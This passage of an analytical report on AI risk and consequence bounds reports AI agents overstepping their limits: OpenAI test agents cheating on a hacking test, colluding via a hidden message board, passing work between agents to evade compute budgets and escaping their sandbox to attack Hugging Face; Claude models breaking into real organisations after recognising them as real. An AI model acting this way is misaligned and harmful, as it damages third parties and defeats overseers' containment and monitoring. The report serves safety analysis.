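| How fast damage can grow | $20,000 a day | As fast as the disease spreads |
| Who can stop it | The company or its bank | Police and health authorities, once they know |
| What the developer can withdraw | Permission to spend | Future answers, but not past ones |

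A user who has received a dangerous answer can keep it for years, pass it on, or combine it with help from another model. Closing the user's account does not undo the disclosure, and the developer controls none of the quantities in *C* = min(*S*, *rt*). Any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA or how quickly doctors can contain an outbreak. For a contagious disease, perhaps nobody can offer a firm limit. A developer in this position usually has to argue that misuse is unlikely to succeed.

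Many agents fall between these cases. An agent that can send emails and publish software has few direct powers, but other people may act on its emails or run its software, and a spending limit doesn't cover the resulting damage.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

A 2025 OpenAI study might look like a consequence bound for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI wanted to release the weights of its gpt-oss model, which anyone could then modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

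They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 hacking exercises. The modified model beat o3, OpenAI's earlier closed model, by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and scored below it on the rest. It did no better than o3 at hacking, and like every model they tested, it failed all the simulated network attacks without hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional-level exercises.

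OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the original model.

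The "worst case" in this study is the highest capability that the testers could produce. The study does not measure damage or supply a consequence bound. If a group with some skill used the model for one step of its work and succeeded, the resulting epidemic could be as large as one caused with a much stronger model. A ceiling on capability limits how much the model raises the chance of success, so in a safety case it would support an inability argument.

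The biology results also show how much a model's capability and the harm it does can differ. On four further tests by SecureBio, one of them on troubleshooting virology experiments, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average. Yet experts in the 2025 survey had associated o3's troubleshooting result with a fivefold rise in epidemic risk. A developer could therefore correctly report that a model was below High even though experts had expected models of its kind to be much more dangerous.

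The estimated limit may be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple supporting software, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers' methods will also improve, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it added little to what was already available. A limit on the added risk from each release has the same weakness as a limit per incident. If ten releases in a row each raise the best open-model score by three points, each increase is small, but the total is thirty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

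### Making society harder to damage

Governments and companies may be able to limit the damage from an attack even when a developer cannot control how attackers use its model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) study measures that reduce harm without changing what AI systems can do or who has them. These measures don't depend on controlling the model, so they also work against misuse of open-weight models.

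They trace harm from the use of an AI system, through an initial harm, to its wider impact. In a cyber attack on a power grid, the initial harm is the grid going down, and the impact includes the deaths and economic losses that follow. Measures can act at each point:

- Avoidance makes harmful use less common, for example through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. It lowers the number of attempts.
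- Defence makes the initial harm less likely or smaller. Using AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them mainly lowers the chance of success.
- Remedy reduces the impact once the initial harm has happened. Backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid lower the severity.

Only measures that reduce severity can support a consequence bound. Most of these are remedies, but some are forms of defence, such as letting very few employees see the most sensitive files. Suppose an attack on a regional grid cuts power for ten days and does $1 billion of damage a day, or $10 billion in total. If the utility can restore power in three days, the damage falls to $3 billion. That figure is a bound only if the utility can show that it can always restore power that quickly, even if the attackers damage equipment that takes months to replace or strike again during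 the repairs. Bernardi and colleagues make a weaker claim, since they define adaptation as reducing *expected* impacts, which a measure can do without ruling out the worst ones.

A developer who relies on resilience depends on generators, staff and budgets that other people control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) attempts to measure resilience, but one of its proposed outcomes is resilience to "forecasted shocks". The result would therefore depend partly on the forecasts that a consequence bound is supposed to do without.

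Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. A safety case should therefore count only measures already in place, since a plan to install backup generators by 2028 does not limit the damage from an attack this year.

### Who decides what is credible?

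Critics object that consequence bounds rely on unstated judgments of probability. To claim that an incident costs at most $80,000, the company has to dismiss, as too unlikely, the chance that the bank's limit fails or that monitors miss the agent for a month.

The critics have a good example from nuclear power. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the American regulators' advisory committee, warned that a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and he estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. With 1,000 reactors, the country could expect one such failure a year. All four reactor manufacturers replied that the event was not credible, and General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in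 100 and one in 10,000. Wellock reports that the dispute lasted 15 years.

Defenders of consequence bounds can reply that a cut-off causes less trouble if the developer states it and gives reasons for it. The nuclear regulators' staff did this during the dispute, with an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and one in ten million for any single scenario. The limit for a single scenario has to be lower because the risks from excluded scenarios add up. The company with the purchasing agent could likewise exclude any scenario that it expects less than once in 1,000 years across all its agents, and publish a list of the excluded scenarios with an estimated frequency for each. Critics could then dispute particular estimates. A scenario expected once in 100,000 years would stay excluded even if its true frequency were 50 times higher.

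I think this reply succeeds, but at a price.

With a stated cut-off, the bound becomes a claim that losses above $80,000 will happen less than once in 1,000 years. This claim describes one point on the exceedance curve and has the same form as the one-in-ten-million objective that Buhl and colleagues used. The forecast of incidents then matters again wherever the limit can fail. If monitors miss their four-day deadline in one incident out of 10,000, two incidents a year lead to a loss above $80,000 about once in 5,000 years, which is within the cut-off. A rise to twenty incidents a year would make such losses happen about once in 500 years, which exceeds the cut-off.

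Very low cut-offs are also hard to verify. Wellock notes that confirming a figure of one in ten million would take generations of operating experience. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by relying on limits that hold by construction. If the agent's only account holds $50,000 and the bank allows no overdraft, an auditor can confirm both facts in an afternoon, without estimating how often the agent will misbehave.

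## When does a higher likelihood leave the worst case unchanged?

A higher likelihood leaves the worst case unchanged when the new evidence concerns only how often harmful events happen and the limits on damage from each event remain in place. Separation is the assumption that both conditions hold. An analyst who can defend this assumption can revise the hazard frequency and keep the rest of the analysis.

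### Rate and severity

Let *λ* again be the hazard frequency, or rate, and suppose that the damage from each event is a random draw from a distribution *F*, where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an event does damage of *x* or less. The exceedance curve is then

*N*(*x*) = *λ*(1 − *F*(*x*))

The worst case is the smallest *x* at which *F*(*x*) reaches 1, because no event does more damage than that. It does not depend on *λ*. If *F*(*x*) never reaches 1, the damage has no upper limit.

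According to the formula, if only the rate has changed, the frequency of events rises by the same factor at every level of damage. That was not the case for the imaginary nuclear plant in the earlier seismic example, where moderate earthquakes became twice as frequent and extreme ones six times as frequent.

A more capable model can change *F* without changing the worst case. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year at a one-step fraud and 100 at a more damaging five-step attack on a power grid. If a model's help raises the chance of completing each step from 40 to 80 percent, successful frauds double from 40 to 80, while successful grid attacks rise from about 1 to about 33. The worst case is still a grid attack. Total successes grow 2.75-fold, but an analyst who multiplied the whole curve by 2.75 would expect about three grid attacks instead of 33.

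News about the number of attackers is therefore easier to separate from severity than news about capability is. If twice as many people of the same kind make the same attempts, the number of successes of each size doubles.

### Four conditions

A higher likelihood of attack leaves the worst case unchanged only if the severity of each attack does not depend on how often attacks happen. Frequent attacks can make each one worse, for example if emergency services are still responding to one when the next begins. They can also make each one milder, because defenders get practice.

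Events should also be independent. The formula for *N*(*x*) holds without independence, since expected numbers add up even when events come in groups, but a forecast for any one year depends on it. Suppose that on average one event a year does more damage than *x*. If the events are independent, about 37 percent of years pass without one. If they come ten at a time because attackers share a jailbreak, about 90 percent of years pass without one, and most of the rest have ten. Simultaneous events may also do more damage than the same events would separately. For example, two hospitals that lose their computers on the same day cannot take each other's patients.

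The attackers and their targets must stay the same in kind. Suppose a developer expects ten events a year, none of which can do more than $50 million of damage. A more sophisticated group then starts using the model and causes one event every ten years, with a limit of $5 billion. The total rate rises by only 1 percent, from 10 to 10.1 events a year, but the worst case rises a hundredfold. The developer can handle this by giving each kind of attacker its own rate and severity distribution and adding the two curves:

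*N*(*x*) = *λ*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) + *λ*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>(*x*))

Separation can then hold within each group even though it fails for the total.

Finally, the upper limit has to come from something that capability does not alter, such as an account balance with no overdraft. A reviewer's ability to spot a suspicious payment does not meet this condition, because a more capable agent may be better at disguising one.

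### The largest event in a year

If all four conditions hold, the worst possible event stays the same. But a higher rate still makes the worst event to expect in a given year more damaging, because more events give more chances for an unusually bad one.

How fast it grows depends on the severity distribution. For heavy-tailed hazards, huge events are rare but not negligible. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which

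1 − *F*(*x*) = (*m*/*x*)<sup>*α*</sup> for *x* ≥ *m*

Here *m* is the minimum damage that counts as an event, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly events become rarer as damage increases. With *α* = 1, one event in ten does more than ten times the minimum damage, compared with one in a hundred with *α* = 2.

To find the typical largest event in a year, set *N*(*x*) equal to 1 and solve for *x*:

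*x* = *m* *λ*<sup>1/*α*</sup>

If events are independent, the year's largest event exceeds this level about 63 percent of the time. Multiplying *λ* by ten multiplies the level by 10<sup>1/*α*</sup>, which is 10 for *α* = 1 and about 3.2 for *α* = 2. The table uses a minimum damage of $1 million. In the last column, no event can cause more than $50 million in damage.

| Events a year | Typical largest, *α* = 2 | Typical largest, *α* = 1 | Typical largest, *α* = 1 with a $50 million limit |
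|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.2 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $32 million | $1 billion | $50 million |

Once the typical largest event reaches the limit, a higher rate only makes events at the limit more frequent. In the last column, about two events a year reach $50 million when there are 100 in total, and about 20 do when there are 1,000.

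The typical largest event grows much more slowly when the tail is thinner. If damage per event follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, each tenfold rise in the rate of events adds only about $2.3 million to the damage from the typical largest event.

A record loss is therefore weak evidence that the severity analysis was wrong if the number of events has also risen. Suppose the largest of last year's ten events did $10 million of damage and the largest of this year's hundred did $100 million. If *α* = 1, the higher rate fully explains the new record. If *α* = 2, the chance of a loss that large among a hundred events is only about 1 percent, and the analyst should look for a change in *F*.

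*α* is hard to estimate from a few events. With 25 events, the standard error is about a fifth of the estimate, so an estimate of 1 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Across that range, ten times as many events could make the typical largest one anywhere from 5 to 46 times as damaging. A developer with a hard limit can state the worst case without a precise estimate of *α*.

The limit on damage also matters for claims about expected harm. If damage follows a Pareto distribution with *α* of 1 or less, the average damage per event is infinite unless something caps the damage. However rare the events are, a developer must therefore show that such a cap exists before it can claim that expected harm is below any threshold.

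### What the analyst can keep

For the hazard with *α* = 1, ten events a year and a limit of $50 million, the average damage per event is about $4.9 million, so expected harm is about $49 million a year. Suppose the risk threshold is $100 million a year and the developer has also promised no more than one event a year above $25 million. The developer expects 0.4 such events a year, so it meets both requirements.

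If new evidence triples the rate, the analyst only has to change one number. She does not need to reassess how much each target could lose or how quickly victims recover. This saves a lot of work when misuse forecasts change every few months and a recovery study takes longer than that.

The safety case nevertheless fails. The worst case is still $50 million, but expected harm rises to $147 million a year, and the expected number of events above $25 million rises to 1.2. By separating frequency from severity, the developer can see which part of the analysis it can reuse, but it still has to compare the new frequencies with every limit it promised to meet.

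### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic assesses whether its Claude models could help people make chemical and biological weapons. It uses one threshold, CB-1, for known weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones. This distinction roughly matches the one between rate and severity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines both thresholds. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons that could cause events at least comparable to COVID-19. The policy gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from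 recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists.

### Does help with known weapons change only the frequency?

The case for separation is fairly strong for a known pathogen. How it spreads and how deadly it is depend mainly on its biology and on how well doctors respond, no matter who releases it. If AI allows more novices to obtain the same pathogen, *λ* rises but the worst case stays the same.

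Most of the evidence is also about likelihood. In a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, participants spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet, although all of them made critical errors. Better plans suggest that more attempts would succeed. The trial did not measure whether a successful attack would kill more people.

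Whether severity changes depends partly on what counts as an event. Anthropic is worried about people who would attempt mass murder anyway and would kill many more with a chemical or biological weapon. If an event is any attempt at mass murder, AI help with such a weapon changes *F* and may well raise the worst case the developer had considered. If an event is the release of a known pathogen, the same help mostly raises *λ*. A developer can use either definition, but cannot estimate severity from past shootings and bombings and then treat AI help as a change in the rate alone.

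Attackers might also choose differently among known weapons. Suppose one successful attack in ten uses a contagious pathogen. If AI help doubles the number of successful attacks and raises the contagious share to three in ten, contagious attacks become six times as frequent. The worst case is still an attack with the worst known pathogen, but an analyst who only doubled *λ* would underestimate the frequency of the most dangerous attacks by a factor of three.

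For chemical weapons, it matters more whether the attacks are independent. Anthropic believes that attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. That is reassuring if the attacks happen one after another. But if one group carries out all of them on the same day, nobody has time to learn from the first, and the analyst should count them as a single event with their combined damage.

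### Why novel weapons reopen the question of severity

In February, Anthropic gave several reasons for treating novel weapons separately from known ones: their impact could be larger, every aspect of them is less certain, and the people likely to build them are more sophisticated. These reasons also weaken the case for assuming that a higher likelihood leaves the worst case unchanged. Past outbreaks offer some evidence of how much damage a known pathogen can do, but there is no such record for a weapon that nobody has made, and existing vaccines might not work against it. The world's population sets an upper limit on deaths, but that limit is too high to support a safety case.

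A modified version of a known pathogen should count as novel for this purpose. NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research aimed to alter how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. It could have had a legitimate purpose, such as better vaccines, but a virus with those changes could cause more damage than past chikungunya outbreaks did.

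In an estimate of total risk to the world, AI might make novel weapons more likely without changing the worst case, because governments may already be able to build them. Anthropic itself cites evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. A safety case for a particular model is narrower, because it covers the harm that the model could contribute to. Once the model can help people build novel weapons, those weapons come within the case's scope, and a limit based on known pathogens no longer covers everything in it.

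The developer can keep its analysis of known weapons and add a second curve for novel ones, with its own rate and severity. The new rate may be very low. Anthropic judged in February that a well-resourced attempt, successful development and use were each plausible, but that the whole sequence was highly unlikely. A low rate keeps the new curve low but doesn't limit how far to the right it extends.

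### Is CB-2 the right trigger?

Under Anthropic's February 2026 definition, a model met the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, and the current version sets a harder capability test by requiring the model to substitute for scarce expertise. The severity test is now easier to meet, because an event comparable to COVID-19 is enough.

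Research that Anthropic cited in February estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, and by some estimates the 1918 influenza killed about 2 percent of the world's population. A weapon could therefore qualify under the current definition even if it were no worse than a known pathogen. If a model crossed CB-2, the developer would need a new argument that the worst case was unchanged, even though crossing it would not prove that the worst case had risen.

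The older wording seems a better trigger for that work. A model could help a team that already has a specialist build a novel weapon sooner, even if the model could not replace the specialist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

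Anthropic's recent assessments show that the gap between its models and CB-2 has become narrow. Its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, places Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but Anthropic found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same position. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1.

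Evidence that a model remains below CB-2 is also slow to collect. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), outside reviewers noted that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. A developer that waits for a clear CB-2 result before studying the severity of novel weapons could spend months relying on a limit derived from known weapons, while its model already helps with both kinds.

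## When does greater capability make the worst case worse?

Greater capability makes the worst case worse when a more capable AI model, or a person using one, can change whatever limits the damage. A firewall, for example, stops only the attackers who cannot get through it, so a developer who relies on one has to reconsider the worst case whenever the capability forecast rises. An account balance is a different kind of limit, because it caps how much can be stolen from the account however capable the attacker is.

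### More break-ins, and worse ones

The skills that get an attacker into a computer network also help him move through it. Suppose a company has four departments on one network, with a barrier in front of each. An attacker has to pass the barriers in order and does $1 million of damage in every department he reaches. If he passes each barrier 30 percent of the time, 100 attempts lead to 30 break-ins, which reach 1.4 departments on average and do about $43 million of damage in total. If AI help raises his chance at each barrier to 60 percent, there are 60 break-ins, which reach 2.2 departments on average and do about $131 million of damage. If break-ins had doubled but still reached only 1.4 departments on average, the total would have been about $85 million.

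One attack can still do at most $4 million in damage, because the company has only four departments. But if the developer assumed that nobody could pass the last barrier, its stated worst case was $3 million, and a more capable model can make that figure wrong.

Barrett and colleagues estimated both effects in nine models of cyber attacks, published in December 2025 for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Barrett and colleagues compared a world in which attackers get no real help from AI with one in which they have the best AI of late 2025, and with another in which they have an AI that can solve every task on two hacking benchmarks.

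Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited supplied estimates for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For the other eight models, Barrett and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

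With the AI of late 2025, estimated yearly harm rose in seven of the nine models. It rose further with an AI that solved every task. None of the four factors in the models (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) accounted for most of the increase across all nine. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI. This lowered the averages, so some of the fall is an artefact of the method.

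The table gives the most likely values for ransomware against smaller firms. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Victim's recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Between the first column and the last, the number of groups rises by about three-quarters and the recovery cost by 17 percent. In this model, AI increases the frequency of attacks more than the damage from each. The ransom estimates are harder to compare because the $165,000 figure without AI is an average that includes the 70 percent of victims who pay nothing, while the figures of about $625,000 with AI apparently exclude them.

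Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The 17 percent figure may well be too low, since simulated experts gave estimates up to 70 percent below those of human experts for quantities such as damage. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The 17 percent has a more basic problem as evidence for a consequence bound, because it describes typical damage. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed and that experts find such tails hard to estimate. They suggest modelling the tail separately. Until someone does, the study offers little evidence about how far AI extends the exceedance curve toward greater damage.

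The human experts' arguments are more useful here than their numbers. Some thought AI would raise recovery costs because attackers would get deeper into the victim's network. Others replied that small firms have so few internal barriers that an attacker who gets in already reaches nearly everything. Ransoms depend mainly on what the victim can afford, but one argument for a higher maximum was that criminals with better AI might find crueller ways to extract money, such as threatening a hospital's patients.

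### Larger targets

The amount a victim can afford to lose is a good limit on damage as long as attackers keep choosing victims of the same size. Barrett and colleagues built two pairs of models, with the same attackers but different targets, to see whether AI would enable attacks on larger victims.

For ransomware, AI hardly increased the number of groups attacking large companies and raised their successes only modestly, while attacks on small firms grew much more. For power utilities, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, especially with the most capable AI, but successful attacks grew more slowly on large utilities than on small ones.

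Even a small shift from small utilities to large ones could greatly increase the damage. The large utility in these models serves 7 to 9 million customers, compared with about 500,000 for the small one, and has roughly ten times as much at stake. If two out of ten successful attacks moved from small utilities to large ones, total damage would nearly triple, although the number of successes would stay at ten.

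The method also has trouble with the attacks most likely to change the worst case. Barrett and colleagues estimate how much AI multiplies attacks that already happen. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the starting figure is zero and any multiple of it is also zero, so someone has to estimate the new frequency from scratch. Barrett and colleagues describe wholly new kinds of attack as a separate problem that would need a different approach.

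### Attackers who look before they choose

Attackers often know something about the defences before they pick a target. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made this point about terrorism in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). A method used by the US Department of Homeland Security relied on this formula, which multiplies the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage if it does (consequence). Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three numbers, that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that a defender can't tell from them how best to divide a budget. He thought analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals given what they know, rather than assign probabilities to their choices directly.

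An invented example shows how far the formula can go wrong. Half of the possible targets have strong defences and little to lose, so an attack on one has a 10 percent chance of success and does $10 million of damage if it succeeds. The other half have weak defences and a lot to lose, with a 90 percent chance of success and $90 million of damage. The average chance is 50 percent and the average damage is $50 million, so the formula gives $25 million per attack. If attackers choose at random, the true figure is $41 million, because attacks are more likely to succeed where they do more damage. If they attack only the weak, valuable targets, it is $81 million.

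Attackers who can see the defences will also react to new ones. Suppose there are two weak, valuable targets and the defender fully secures one. The attackers would all go to the other, and harm would not fall. With a fixed chance of attack on each target, the formula would wrongly halve the expected harm.

Defenders of the formula can reply that the problem is how people use it. An analyst gets the right answer in both examples if she estimates the chance of attack, the chance of success and the damage separately for each target, adds up the products, and updates the chance of attack when the defences change. The US National Research Council took a similar position in its 2010 review of the department's risk analysis. It accepted that risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but agreed with Cox that simple multiplication is inadequate for terrorism because the three usually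 depend on one another. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended probabilistic methods as useful but doubted that any single method would be enough.

Modelling the attackers' choices requires the analyst to guess what they want and how much they know. An attacker with poor information might do little better than choose at random, in which case $81 million would be too high.

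A developer that wants a consequence bound can avoid much of this dispute by assuming that attackers will choose the most damaging target they can reach. It then doesn't need to forecast their preferences, but it still has to know which targets they can reach, and a capability revision changes that. Suppose the developer left a national power grid out of its analysis because attackers had a one in a million chance of succeeding against it. If a new model raises that chance to one in a hundred, the developer has to add the grid to the analysis.

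### Running out of responders

Capability can also raise the damage from each event by raising the number of events. Suppose a response team can contain ten incidents a month, at a cost of $1 million each. Any further incident goes unattended and costs $10 million. With *n* incidents in a month, the loss in millions of dollars is

*L*(*n*) = min(*n*, 10) + 10 × max(*n* − 10, 0)

Eight incidents cost $8 million. Sixteen cost $70 million, because the team contains ten for $10 million and the other six cost $60 million. Doubling the number of incidents therefore raises the loss almost ninefold, even though the attacks themselves are no worse. The most that one incident can cost also rises, from $1 million to $10 million.

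The number of real incidents varies from month to month. If they occur independently at an average of eight a month, about 18 percent of months have more than ten, and the average loss is close to $12 million. A developer who calculated the loss from the average number of incidents would therefore underestimate it by about a third, even before any revision. At an average of 16 incidents a month, the average loss is about $71 million.

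The same thing can happen without more attacks. If a more capable model makes each incident take twice as long to contain, the team can handle only five a month, and eight incidents cost $35 million. Attackers who know about the team could also strike many places at once. But defenders can use AI too, and if that let the team contain 20 incidents a month, 16 incidents would cost $16 million. Barrett and colleagues left improved defences out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say the models could include such defences.

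A developer can reduce the danger by deciding in advance what happens when nobody is free to respond. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own AI agents. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the agents' activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If 16 of these alerts arrived together and staff had time to check only ten, they would pause the activity behind the other six. OpenAI would lose some research time, but the damage would not keep growing before staff could check the remaining alerts.

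### Five hundred copies of one agent

The $80,000 limit on the purchasing agent in the earlier example applied to one agent. If the company runs 500 copies, each with the same limit, together they can cost it $40 million.

How likely that is depends on whether the agents fail independently. If they do, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the company should expect five failures, and the chance of more than 15 is below one in 10,000. The chance that all 500 fail is negligible. But the copies share weights and usually instructions, so a trick that fools one will probably fool many others. Reliability engineers allow for this by estimating the share of failures that have a common cause. If that share is a tenth, and a common cause affects every copy, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing the whole $40 million.

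A shared limit would restore the bound. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $2 million to the agents together over any four days, a fault common to all the agents that the company catches within four days costs at most $2 million. The company then has to manage with an average of $1,000 a day per agent instead of $20,000.

Adding up the limits also assumes that the agents do not help one another, but agents in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI did. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that it ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and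 datasets.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, says the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to cheat on the test. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI found that sharing discoveries and computing power let the agents achieve far more than any one of them might have alone. The damage from 1,200 cooperating agents can therefore exceed 1,200 times the damage from one.

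The group also got around the limit on each agent's computing budget by passing work from one agent to another. Axios reports that as the agent that created the message board ran low on its budget, it handed its work to a successor with more left.

Some copies read the board and refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Because copies can differ this much, an analyst shouldn't assume that a common fault affects all of them. The refusals gave Hugging Face little protection, though, because hundreds of other copies went ahead.

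Even the estimated number of agents was revised upward. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed the investigators' figure of about 700.

### When the boundary fails

OpenAI's test was supposed to be unable to damage outside companies. The agents had no permission to use the internet, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox. However, the sandbox was connected to an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had a limited internet connection. The agents combined previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They then ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

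The time limit failed as well. OpenAI says an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on the package service in early July did not know how significant those observations were. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents had regained access to the internet and a message board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eleven days later and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

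The incident led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, and it found a different kind of failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, the connection was open without either company knowing. Across six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, models used the connection to break into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

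The models behaved differently when they met evidence that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, having reasoned that the registry was part of the simulation. Within about an hour, the software had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems.
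- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Capability contributed to the two companies' failures in different ways. OpenAI's agents needed it to escape their test environment, while Anthropic's models already had an open route to the internet and used only basic techniques to break into systems there. A much weaker model might have reached the internet and done no harm, so a gap that was nearly harmless last year can become dangerous as models improve, even if nobody changes the test environment.

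The six runs had a common cause, a misconfiguration that applied to every run in the affected environments, and Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. Their low rate, about one in 23,500, should therefore give a developer only limited reassurance. The number of runs is also a poor guide to the damage, because a single run by Mythos 5 affected 15 systems. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models will stop when they should.

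### Which limits would have held?

The table compares the limits that the two companies might have relied on.

| Limit | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Failed: agents got through an internal service | Failed: the connection was open |
| Each agent works alone | Failed: about 1,200 communicated | No sign of failure |
| The model refuses to attack real systems | Failed: some refused, about 700 did not | Failed: one model stopped, but only after a break-in |
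| Prompt detection | Failed: eleven days | Failed: about three months for the earliest case |
| No access to customer data | Held, according to OpenAI | Held, according to Anthropic |

The limit in the last row held for Anthropic because it ran the tests on dedicated machines with no connection to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. A model that was better at persuading itself that the data was part of the exercise still could not have reached it.

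A similar separation from the internet would probably have protected Hugging Face. If OpenAI had loaded the necessary software onto a service with no outside connection, the agents could not have used that service's flaws to reach the internet. They might still have found one another and attacked OpenAI's own research systems, so the worst case would have been less severe but still harmful. Anthropic needed a simpler safeguard. It says that checking every internet path before testing began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the following day.

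OpenAI has since built controls so that compromising one machine or service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. These controls are an improvement, but in July the agents combined several flaws. If two barriers each stop 99 percent of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. If a model can defeat each barrier half the time, one attempt in four gets through both. Adding another barrier of the same kind therefore helps less against more capable models, which are the ones the developer most needs it to stop.

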